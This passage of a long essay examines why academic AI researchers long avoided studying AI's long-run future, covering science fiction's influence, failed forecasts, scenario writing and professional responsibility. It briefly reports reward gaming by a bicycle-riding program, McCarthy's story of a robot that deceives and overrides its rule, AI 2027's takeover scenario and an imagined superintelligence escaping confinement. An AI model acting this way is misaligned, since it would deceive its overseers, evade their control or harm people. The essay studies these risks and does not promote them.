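- **Ethics:** one researcher thought about the nature of minds through Andrei Tarkovsky's films, and another credited *Madame Bovary* with making her more self-aware about ethics.
- **Social futures:** Banks's novels about a society run by benevolent machines helped some researchers picture where their work might lead.

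The fourth role partly supports the view that the link with science fiction has kept researchers away, since it includes researchers telling the public that their work is not like the films. The last role is the most closely related to AI's long-run future, but a researcher can use Banks's fiction to imagine a future society without publishing anything about it.

Dillon says stories of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a technical magazine in 1945, though people commonly credit his fiction with inventing it. One of his novels did inspire Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory trying, without success, to design a space elevator.

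The study was a pilot, and Dillon wants larger ones to test its six categories. Interviews with twenty people in one country can show that a role exists, but not how common it is. The interviewees were also recalling their own influences, and someone who enjoyed both robots and Asimov as a child may not know which interest came first. The larger problem is that all twenty had become AI researchers, so the study could not include anyone whom science fiction had put off the field.

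Dillon also worries that shared favourites may keep some people out, particularly if most of the authors are white Anglo-American men. A newcomer who has never read Asimov could feel out of place in a common room named after him.

Other evidence that science fiction has drawn researchers in is mostly anecdotal. DeFalco reports in *Reading Robots* that robot designers often name *Star Wars*, Asimov and Pixar films as inspirations for how their machines look and behave. The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque defined AI as research into getting computers to act as they do in films, and McCarty (2022) thinks, in *AI & SF?*, that he was serious.

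Wiener used older stories to explain his main technical worry. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his use of W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener said that magic grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for, and he expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. Although the story has no robot in it, it gave his readers a quick way to understand the problem of a badly specified goal.

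### Counting the references

If science fiction embarrassed computer scientists, they might avoid mentioning it in their papers. Philipp Jordan, then a doctoral student at the University of Hawaii, worked on three studies that tried to count such mentions. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) covers the main papers of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues, 2019) looks for 18 famous screen robots in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research* (Jordan, 2019) uses IEEE Xplore, a much larger engineering library.

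| Study | Where they searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | 5,812 CHI papers | 83 papers with the phrase "science fiction" or a variant, 52 of them relevant |
| Mubin and colleagues | ACM Digital Library | 121 relevant mentions of the robots in 102 publications, from 1973 to 2017 |
| Jordan | IEEE Xplore | 1,647 papers with the phrase, of which he analysed a random 500 |

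The relevant CHI papers make up only 0.9% of the total, and 51 of the 83 mention science fiction only once. Some of the 31 that Jordan and colleagues set aside just list it as a genre, as in a study of which video games people like. Later writers have made the result sound bigger. *Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (2025), for example, cites all 83 as papers that incorporate science fiction "as a point of analysis".

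The searches miss some references, because a paper can discuss HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, without using the phrase "science fiction". But even if the true count were several times higher, the subject would still be marginal, and Jordan calls it a "niche topic" in the IEEE papers.

A low count doesn't prove that researchers are embarrassed by science fiction, since most papers on computer networks have no reason to mention a novel. How they mention it is more informative. In the IEEE sample, mentions appear mainly in opinion pieces, most often as a source of inspiration, which suggests that researchers feel freer to mention fiction where they don't have to report results. Mubin and colleagues found that most mentions of 18 popular fictional robots were neutral or utopian, and concluded that computer scientists underuse fiction's darker side. We would expect this if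 researchers liked the stories but avoided the frightening ones. However, the 18 robots are not a random sample of fictional machines, and people who build robots for the home have good reason to cite the friendly ones.

More than a third of the 83 CHI papers appeared between 2015 and 2017. The conference was also growing, so their share of all CHI papers may have risen less than their number.

### Stories by and for computer scientists

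The profession has also published and taught science fiction openly. CHI invited novelists, including Vinge, to speak on panels in 1992 and 1999. Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the main professional society, has run a column of short stories and speculative essays about computing called "Future Tense". The magazine kept the column separate from its research articles.

Some of the field's founders wrote fiction. Minsky published a novel with Harry Harrison, *The Turing Option* (1992), about an AI researcher who uses his own work to recover from a brain injury. John McCarthy put a short story, "The Robot and the Baby", on his Stanford website in the early 2000s. In it, a household robot has orders not to let children become attached to it, but a neglected baby in its care is dying from lack of affection. The robot calculates that saving the baby matters more than the rule,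 and pretends to love the baby. Although he had called Weizenbaum's book moralistic, McCarthy used the story to work through a hard moral problem, testing his opinion that engineers should not give robots emotions.

Teachers have used stories for a similar purpose. Jordan (2018), in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, cites a 2012 panel on science fiction at ACM's conference on computing education. Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist who took part, later worked with Emanuelle Burton and Nicholas Mattei on "How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction" (Communications of the ACM, 2018), which describes an ethics course built on stories. They argued that students who meet a dilemma in an unfamiliar world are less likely to fall back on opinions they already hold. A class might read E. M. Forster's "The Machine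 Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms and depend on a failing machine. Students could then discuss what each character owes the others before debating real technology.

Such a course counts as engagement when it covers the long-run future of AI, but an ethics class does not make that future a research topic. A student could also finish this course without learning why a machine might resist correction.

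Researchers have also begun to use fiction as raw material. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws on several hundred works, from Forster to Banks, to try to make robots behave better. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes hypotheses from stories but does not rest any step of its argument on them, which would meet Yudkowsky's objection to treating stories as evidence. It finds an early version of the symbol grounding problem (how symbols come to mean anything) in Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", about a library that holds every possible book, most of them gibberish.

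### Experiments in imagined futures

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, published in *Nature*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) use the science fiction label for a proposed method of testing how people would behave with technologies that do not exist yet. Researchers describe or simulate the technology, randomly assign participants to different versions of it, and measure what they choose or do.

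Their main example is their own work on driverless cars. From 2016 they asked people what such a car should do when it cannot avoid killing somebody. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that put their passengers first. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. Other researchers have put participants in virtual reality, or had them work under a robot boss whose decisions a hidden experimenter controls.

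Rahwan and colleagues suggest that behavioural scientists neglected such experiments because it is hard to know whether the results will hold. Participants may fail to imagine how they would really react. The technology may turn out differently, as when researchers in the 2000s asked people about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, which nobody has since developed. Society may also change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. These doubts kept researchers away, so no community formed to develop better methods, and the doubts remained.

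They call this explanation plausible but do not test it. Unlike the deterrence account, it does not involve the reputation of science fiction. They chose the name themselves and *Nature* printed it, which is one sign that by 2025 the label does not prevent publication, at least for established researchers with a method that reviewers recognise. It is weaker evidence about computing departments, since Shariff is a psychologist and Bonnefon works at a school of economics.

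The method also leaves out most of the long run. Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose technologies that have at least reached a small prototype, effects that appear within the length of an experiment, and changes of moderate size. They recommend breaking AI into narrower applications and warn that its "civilization-changing scenarios" are hard to design experiments around. Under these rules, researchers could test one scene from "With Folded Hands" but not its whole world. They could offer people in a driving simulator a machine that drives twice or a hundred times as safely as they do, and see how many let it drive. The experiment would not show what happens to people who haven't driven for thirty years.

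The blog Naked Capitalism objects that scientists generally don't know in advance which questions to ask, citing the nanotechnology surveys as an example. This is a fair warning about any single study, but it is less damaging to a programme of many low-cost studies, where a few good guesses could justify the rest. This approach produced the experiment on delegation and dishonesty in the 2026 AI100 report. *Concept 2*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development page on science fiction science at Rahwan's centre, lists the experiment as a key reference.

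### Scenarios, and critics who see too much fiction

Scenario writers write about the upheavals that Rahwan and colleagues advise experimenters to avoid. The best known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows an invented company month by month as its AI systems take over its research. The story has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and the machines kill nearly everyone, and another in which it slows down and keeps control.

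*AI 2027* reads like a story but comes with separate forecasts of computing power, research speed and other quantities. Readers can check these forecasts, unlike a vague warning or Williamson's humanoids. The story still has the weakness Yudkowsky described, since each added detail makes the whole more vivid but less likely. A story also has to be set in a particular year, and the one in the title misled people, since Kokotajlo's own median date at the time was 2028.

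Some critics think fiction has shaped speculation about AI's future far too much. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2026) lists science fiction with religiosity, "intellectual charlatanism" and dubious academic research as influences that make such speculation troublesome and sometimes harmful. His main targets are the study of existential risk and the effective altruism movement, which funds much of it. *Culture in the Code* (2026) traces Silicon Valley's beliefs about AI mainly to English-language science fiction of the mid-twentieth century. It argues that people who fear AGI and people who want to hasten it both assume it is inevitable. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), critical scholars of AI reject such grand narratives and focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance.

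The claim about influence has some support. The authors and films that recur in Jordan's IEEE sample are a narrow, mostly Western selection from the twentieth century, although a search for an English phrase in a largely English-language library was bound to favour them. But the premise of inevitability does not fit everyone who fears AGI. Bill Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, which would make no sense if that work were inevitable.

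A belief can be true wherever it came from. Grba's list puts his targets outside respectable scholarship, as the label "science fiction" can, but it would persuade a doubtful reader only if he also showed where their reasoning fails. Fiction's influence matters when it distorts what people consider. Musa Giuliano argues that fiction shifts how probable different scenarios seem to researchers and the public. To test this, someone could check whether expert scenarios keep features that stories require but that need not occur in reality, such as a single dominant machine or a decisive moment when control is lost. *AI 2027* has both, though most of the writers Eden discusses have at least dropped the malevolent robot.

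If the critics are right about the influence, fiction kept only some researchers away from AI's long-run future. Those who didn't mind the association may have written about the subject in independent institutes and companies, while those who did mind stayed in computing departments and wrote about something else. That would explain why a field full of Asimov's readers published so little on his subject. Researchers could test this by asking a large sample of AI authors what they read when young and whether they worry about sounding like science fiction, then comparing the answers with what each has published.

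## Were there good scientific reasons to leave the long run alone?

Researchers may have had better reasons than embarrassment about science fiction to leave AI's long-run future alone. By the mid-1970s, a series of forecasts had failed and the public had heard too many promises. Researchers also had no advanced system to study and plenty of unsolved problems to work on. Each of these reasons has a good reply, but the replies were much weaker in 1975 than they are now.

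### The forecasting record

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version of the address, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

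Simon's evidence was a handful of early successes. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another looked for proofs of theorems, and a third designed small electric motors. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his warning that successful examples were "still very few". Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in a book chapter on Simon that psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily.

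The chess prediction came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. Many early researchers had believed that a great chess program would reveal the core of human intelligence, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. They were wrong about what the milestone would mean as well as when it would arrive, and the mistake about its meaning matters more to anyone reasoning about consequences.

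In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work on AI, for an independent opinion of the field. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, including Good, Michie and McCarthy. The *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), contains his survey and several specialists' replies. Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

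Lighthill put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has 30 options at every step, looking four steps ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two steps further, so faster hardware would not solve the problem. He found that programs worked well only when people had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge about a narrow problem.

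Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised comparing earlier predictions with results before believing the new ones. It was good advice, and both dates passed without such machines.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts.

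This record gives a better reason to leave the long run alone than the general uncertainty of the future. If forecasters consistently err in one direction, readers can correct for it. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he expected. The 2016 survey's combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at everything within 45 years. Multiplying that by four would give 180 years, long enough to leave the problem to later generations.

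### How strong is the record?

The correction depends on very little data. Of the 65 individual forecasts Muehlhauser studied in a later version of the same collection, only five came from the earliest AI scientists, and only three were made between 1971 and 1992. He also found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view of how fast the field would move towards human-level machines. If optimists were more willing than doubters to name a date, the surviving forecasts will make the field look more reckless than it was.

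Some of the famous quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

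Muehlhauser is less convincing when he defends Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. He points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people can keep some jobs even if machines can do all of them. In context, the forecast is less alarming for workers, but its claim about what machines would be able to do is not much more modest.

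Other people judged the prospects well. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which components performed functions as groups rather than individually. Neural networks later did both jobs in roughly this way. In 1963 Shannon wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from imitating neurons within a decade or two, and that machines taking over was a distant problem, if it was one at all. At the 1961 discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs responded to McCarthy and Minsky's optimism by asking how long he would have to wait.

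The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that the methods of the time would not lead to human-level machines. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly answered it. Muehlhauser guesses that after fewer than 15 hours with the field and its optimists, he might have believed the hype, but that more than 40 hours of serious study would probably have brought him close to Shannon's view. He admits that he made this guess with hindsight, but if he is right, more careful work on the long run would have improved the forecasts, and the early failures were a poor reason to stop.

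### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best models then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, so progress that they had expected to take nearly four years took less than one. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on another test, which measured whether programs could still recognise deliberately altered images.

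The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked participants in a 2022 tournament when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 2.3%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-level scores in July 2025. In 2026, the institute concluded from newer test results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress. Stanford's AI100 panel admitted much the same about its predecessors.

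Some forecasts from the same period still look too optimistic. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but there were none.

These are selected examples, but they suggest that people have underestimated how quickly test scores would improve and how long machines would take to replace workers. A program that replaces a radiologist has to deal with problems that a test leaves out, such as rare cases, old equipment and liability for mistakes. Multiplying the time in every forecast by four would have improved Musk's but made the MATH forecasts worse.

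Extrapolating a trend does not avoid the problem, because someone has to decide how long the trend will last. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams projected the growth of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Rodney Brooks gave another example in his 2017 article on mistakes in AI predictions. The iPod's storage rose from 10 to 160 gigabytes between 2002 and 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, an iPod in 2017 would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year held 256, because hardly anyone needed more.

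Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical facts. This is a good reason for computer scientists to be modest, since a computing degree gives no special knowledge of how long a trend will last. But historians who understand technological change may know little about computing, so neither group can answer the question well alone.

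### How uncertainty affects the time to start

Suppose preparing for machines that outperform people takes *L* years of research. If the work starts now, the chance of finishing too late is the chance that the machines arrive within *L* years.

The 2016 survey's combined forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Both figures fit a straight line that rises by about 1.1 percentage points a year. On that line, preparation that takes 20 years has about a 22% chance of finishing too late, even though the chance of arrival doesn't reach 50% for 45 years. Starting ten years later would raise the chance of finishing too late to about 33%.

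Someone who distrusts all such forecasts can reject these percentages, but then cannot be reassured by the 45 years either. Uncertainty about timing spreads the probability over more dates, including early ones. Anyone confident that the machines are far away needs a positive reason, such as an obstacle that nobody knows how to overcome. Lighthill had such a reason in 1973, so his scepticism was better founded than a general distrust of prediction.

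The machines might turn out to be harmless, so the chance of disaster is lower than 22%. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as extinction. Multiplying 22% by 5% gives about 1%, though this is crude because some respondents may have assumed that people would prepare in time. A 1% chance of such an outcome would justify a lot of work, if the work helped.

The calculation also assumes that a year of research now achieves as much as a year of research later. If waiting ten years gave researchers systems to experiment on, and this cut the preparation from 20 years to ten, the work would finish in the same year whether it started now or after the wait.

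The best defence of the researchers of the 1970s is that early preparation would have meant spending their careers on machines built by the methods of the time, which the field later largely abandoned. In Michie's 1972 poll, 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years. If we treat that share as a rough probability, anyone who thought preparation would take 20 years should have started at once. But to decide when to start, we also need to know what early work can achieve.

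### Nothing to experiment on

Michael Littman, who later chaired the 2021 AI100 panel, thought early safety work could achieve very little. In an interview, he accepted raising awareness and exploring possibilities, but compared proposing specific safety mechanisms to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

Yampolskiy quotes this in a 2023 survey of sceptical arguments, written with Vemir Ambartsoumean, and replies that AI safety researchers have published a significant number of papers. Littman had no need to deny that people can write papers on the subject, because his point was that the mechanisms might not fit the eventual machines.

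His own analogy suggests a better answer, which is that some knowledge about safety depends only on general principles, while some requires the actual machine. Physicists knew long before cars that the deceleration of a moving body depends on how far it travels while stopping. A passenger who hits something hard at 50 kilometres an hour and stops within five centimetres experiences about 200 times the force of gravity. If the passenger stops over half a metre, it is about 20 times. A physicist in 1800 could have worked this out and concluded that fast vehicles need something soft in front of the passenger, but could not have designed a sensor that inflates a bag in a few hundredths of a second.

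The off-switch model belongs with the general principles because it works the same way whether the machine runs on logical rules or a neural network. But it leaves open how to make a neural network uncertain in the right way, and researchers needed working networks to investigate that.

Brooks objected to a different sort of untestable claim. In his 2017 article, he warned that people imagine future technology as magic, with no limits, and answer every doubt by giving it more power. If someone argues that a superintelligence could not escape from a sealed computer, the reply is that it would be clever enough to find a way, so no observation could count against the claim. His objection applies to some writing about superintelligence, but not when the writer states the machine's goal and options and derives what it will do, because a critic can check the derivation.

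Researchers also had small test systems earlier than the airbag analogy implies. In 1998 two Danish physicists, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, used rewards to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but did not penalise it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it approached the target. Students could reproduce this version of Wiener's bottle factory problem and try to fix it, but almost nobody was studying it as a safety problem at the time.

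### The cost to present problems

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, made the best-known case for putting present problems first. In 2015, when he was leading research at the Chinese company Baidu, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Work on a problem that may never arise could be entirely wasted, whereas people already hurt by a problem, such as those who have lost jobs, can say whether a solution works.

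Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean quote Stuart Russell's reply that the comparison leaves out the fact that companies and universities already spend heavily on making AI more capable. Russell thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

This reply works better against Ng in 2015 than against a researcher in 1975. When Ng spoke, DeepMind had been openly trying to build general intelligence for several years, and OpenAI announced the same ambition that December. In 1975 most funders wanted much narrower work, so a researcher could reasonably say that nobody had committed to building general intelligence.

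Work on safety takes researchers' time away from other priorities, although Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean also argue that the two are not an either-or choice. Researchers were sometimes very scarce. At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Roger Schank of Yale reported that an official from the Pentagon's research agency had more money than researchers to spend it on. Schank complained that companies were hiring away the few people who worked on hard scientific questions.

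But the loss to present work also depends on how much effort anyone proposes to move. According to the LessWrong count, the main machine learning conferences accepted so few safety papers in 2019 that doubling the number would have diverted only about one paper in 300. Ng's argument could justify keeping most researchers on present problems, which hardly anyone disputed. But it can justify such a small share of safety papers only if additional ones would have been almost worthless, so it depends on Littman's argument that early work achieves little.

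### Did talking about the future cause the winters?

Many researchers were also cautious because excited talk had already damaged the field. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, by the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976), describes AI as "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the programs understood. He suggested calling such a procedure "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. In a summary of the paper, Ireson-Paine enjoys its portrait of a researcher who treats finding the faults in version I of a program as the same as having written version II.

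Researchers who could not describe their current programs accurately had good reason not to predict those of 2020. But McDermott was criticizing claims about existing programs and what their next versions would do, and his advice to be honest about results is compatible with speculation that people label as speculation. He also wrote that researchers were privately proud of exploring weird ideas, and rightly so, because that was the only way to make progress.

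McDermott chaired the 1984 panel, where he used the term "AI Winter". He described a worst case in which, within five years, the American Strategic Computing Initiative collapsed, Japan's Fifth Generation project failed, companies lost interest, and researchers renamed their projects to get funding. He thought even a milder version unlikely, but much of the worst case came about. According to a 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new AI spending in 1988, and the Japanese project quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s.

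The promises behind this collapse concerned commercial products. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions in a narrow area, and had little to do with human-level machines. Schank expected the trouble to start when companies that had set up AI groups were disappointed with the results and complained to the Defense Department. Long-run speculation played a small part in the collapse, so avoiding it would have done little to prevent the winter.

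Speculation about the long run may have had more to do with the cuts of the 1970s, since Lighthill mentioned the predictions for 2000 and the long appeal of robots in fiction. But his detailed criticism concerned machine translation, speech recognition and robots that could barely handle blocks on a table. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in "There Was No 'First AI Winter'" that there was no general AI winter in that decade and that the AI community grew steadily. One measure of that growth in his lecture slides rises from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. His article "How the AI Boom Went Bust", in *Communications of the ACM*, places the real winter in the late 1980s. If he is right, British researchers had good reason to remember the 1970s as a punishment, but the field as a whole had less reason to do so.

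The journalist Mitchell Waldrop, who covered AI for *Science*, told the 1984 audience that the field should "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" by thinking soberly about the long run and taking a position as a community. He had just attended a seminar organised by Isaac Asimov, where members of the public tried to write a "human impact statement" for AI. They feared surveillance, unemployment and the loss of control over their lives. Waldrop argued that if researchers had something substantive to say, reporters would not have to strain for sensational headlines. Schank answered that the press was irrelevant.

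Hype can also do harm in a way that Waldrop did not consider. Fisher and Severini note that people who believe transformative AI is coming have a reason to build it before their rivals do. Warnings about such AI can therefore speed up its development. This seems to have happened at least once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reasons to want to say this about a critic, but his statement is still the best evidence that silence might have been safer.

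This argument is weaker as a defence of universities. Yudkowsky worked outside them, and their reserve did not stop investors from reading him. Once the idea was circulating, academics who kept quiet left the discussion to people who wanted to raise money or promote a cause.

### Which reasons held, and when?

In 1975 a computer scientist had good reasons not to start a research programme on controlling superhuman machines. The methods of the day had run into the combinatorial explosion, nobody knew what would replace them, and there was little to experiment on. These reasons did not apply to small projects that needed no machine, such as repeating Michie's poll every ten years or answering Dreyfus properly.

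By 2005 the argument about testing had weakened somewhat. Programs that learned from rewards had been exploiting badly chosen ones for years, and a doctoral student could have studied the cleaning robot and the vase in a simple simulation. There was still no sign that general machines were close, and researchers who remembered the late 1980s were sensible to avoid promising any. That was a good reason to keep the subject small, perhaps a few dozen people in a field of thousands, but hardly a reason to leave it almost entirely to outsiders.

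After 2020, researchers could run experiments on general-purpose language models, including tests of whether a model follows its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. The timing had also changed, because the date with even odds in the 2024 survey was only 18 years away. A 20-year programme of preparation would therefore be more likely than not to finish too late. The forecasting record still gives academics a good reason not to name a year for AGI, and nobody can yet experiment on a machine far more capable than people. But computing departments can still study how the systems they already use behave when their goals are badly specified.

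## Does the field bear responsibility for the gap?

For about thirty years, Stuart Russell has been asking his colleagues what happens if the field succeeds. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What if we do succeed?" They took the idea from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young man unsettles a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if everybody agreed with them. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". According to the charity evaluator GiveWell's interview notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he came away with the impression that most people in the field did not want to discuss the long-term effects of major advances.

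At the field's international conference in 2013, Russell put the question to a panel that included a former president of AAAI. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he called success "the biggest event in human history" and added that it might be the last. The next year, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined in *The Independent* that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They argued that people would not just reply that they would leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how they were treating AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), as TIME recounts, Russell turned this into an exchange of emails. The aliens announce that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity's account sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

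The argument behind the joke goes roughly like this:

- People who pursue a powerful technology, and can foresee its effects better than others can, ought to study those effects.
- Academic computer scientists were pursuing machines as intelligent as people, and were the best placed to foresee the effects.
- They did not study them.
- They therefore failed in a duty, and the gap is partly their fault.

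The comparison with aliens is too harsh on the field because the aliens give a date and will certainly come, while nobody has ever known when human-level machines would arrive, or whether they would. But it also understates the field's responsibility, since AI researchers are trying to build these machines and humanity did not invite the aliens.

Russell also asked for less than the joke suggests. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's timeline of "say eighty years" and reads Russell as asking for only a few people to look into the problem. A field could sensibly refuse to move half its researchers onto machines that might be eighty years away, but refusing to move a dozen is harder to justify.

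### What the profession asks of its members

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current Code of Ethics in 2018. Section 1.2 says members should avoid harm, beginning with careful thought about everyone a decision might affect. Section 2.5 says they should evaluate computer systems and their impacts thoroughly, "including analysis of possible risks", and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. It also says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, those responsible should keep reassessing it while it is in use, or not deploy it. Under Section 2.7, members should help the public understand computing and its consequences.

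These clauses suit a company about to release a language model. They apply less well to a professor who proves a theorem about learning algorithms, because she has no system to evaluate or deploy. Only section 2.7 clearly applies to where her work might lead in forty years, and it recommends informing the public, not starting a research programme.

A code adopted in 2018 can't be used to condemn what people did in 1985. But the general duty to analyze possible risks was not new in 2018, since ACM's 1992 code already included it in almost the same words.

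The moral claim does not depend on a professional code, though it may need weakening. Inventors often leave the study of side effects to other specialists. Engineers developed CFC refrigerants in the 1920s, and in 1974 the University of California chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases would damage the ozone layer. The engineers did not have to do the atmospheric chemistry themselves, but somebody had to, and more than forty years passed before anyone did. A more defensible duty is to make sure that somebody competent studies the effects.

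### Can a field be at fault?

Blaming a field is hard to make sense of, because a field has no mind and can't decide anything. In 1970, the philosopher Virginia Held considered the related question of whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible for doing nothing. She thought they could, if any reasonable person would have seen that they should organise themselves. In her view, passengers who watch one stranger strangle another can't excuse themselves by saying that none of them could have stopped the attacker alone.

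Held's condition is hard to meet. Everyone in a train carriage can see what is happening, but in 1975 reasonable computer scientists disagreed about whether AI would ever be dangerous.

A group can also leave a job undone when everyone in it behaves reasonably. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* people gains *v* if at least one of them does a job, and anyone who does it gives up *c*. If they all choose independently, and nobody would gain by changing their own odds of volunteering, the chance that nobody volunteers is (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). When *c* is a tenth of *v*, that chance is 1% for two people and about 10% for a thousand. Larger groups are more likely to fail because each person relies more on the others.

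The model leaves out people like Good, who plainly enjoyed such work and would have made sacrifices to do it. It is still a guide to where fault may lie, because the dilemma disappears when an organisation can assign the work. GiveWell's notes list the lack of an international organisation as one reason AI researchers gave little attention to long-term risks. But AAAI could appoint panels, and American funders could commission plans. AAAI is responsible for its panel's suggestion in 2009 that experts reassure the public, and the organisers of the 2019 roadmap for the subjects they left out. These were specific decisions by people who could have decided otherwise, so they are easier to criticise fairly than forty years of silence by thousands of researchers.

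### Who was best placed, and when?

Russell is more lenient about dates than his joke suggests. In 2014 he told GiveWell that the case for delay was not as strong as it had been five to ten years earlier, which implies that it once had some force, perhaps as late as 2009. He also thought that researchers had neglected the risks partly because they had no obvious framework for studying them rigorously. He thought the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, were unlikely to fund such work until a framework existed, which left researchers without the usual funding for developing one.

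In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) judged Bostrom's book by far the best work yet on superintelligence. He credited Bostrom's training as a philosopher for his skill at finding holes in superficially promising ways to control one. But none of the better solutions in the book was detailed enough for anyone to build soon, and computer scientists could have helped most by working out those details.

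They could also have helped the sceptics. Brundage quotes an objection that Yoshua Bengio made in 2015. Bengio thought AI research might one day hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than people. If so, more computing power would produce machines about as clever as people, with faster access to facts. Bengio, who knew the mathematics, was applying the combinatorial difficulty that Lighthill had described to Good's argument. He made the objection to a reporter from *Popular Science*, and a careful paper on it would have been valuable whether or not he turned out to be right.

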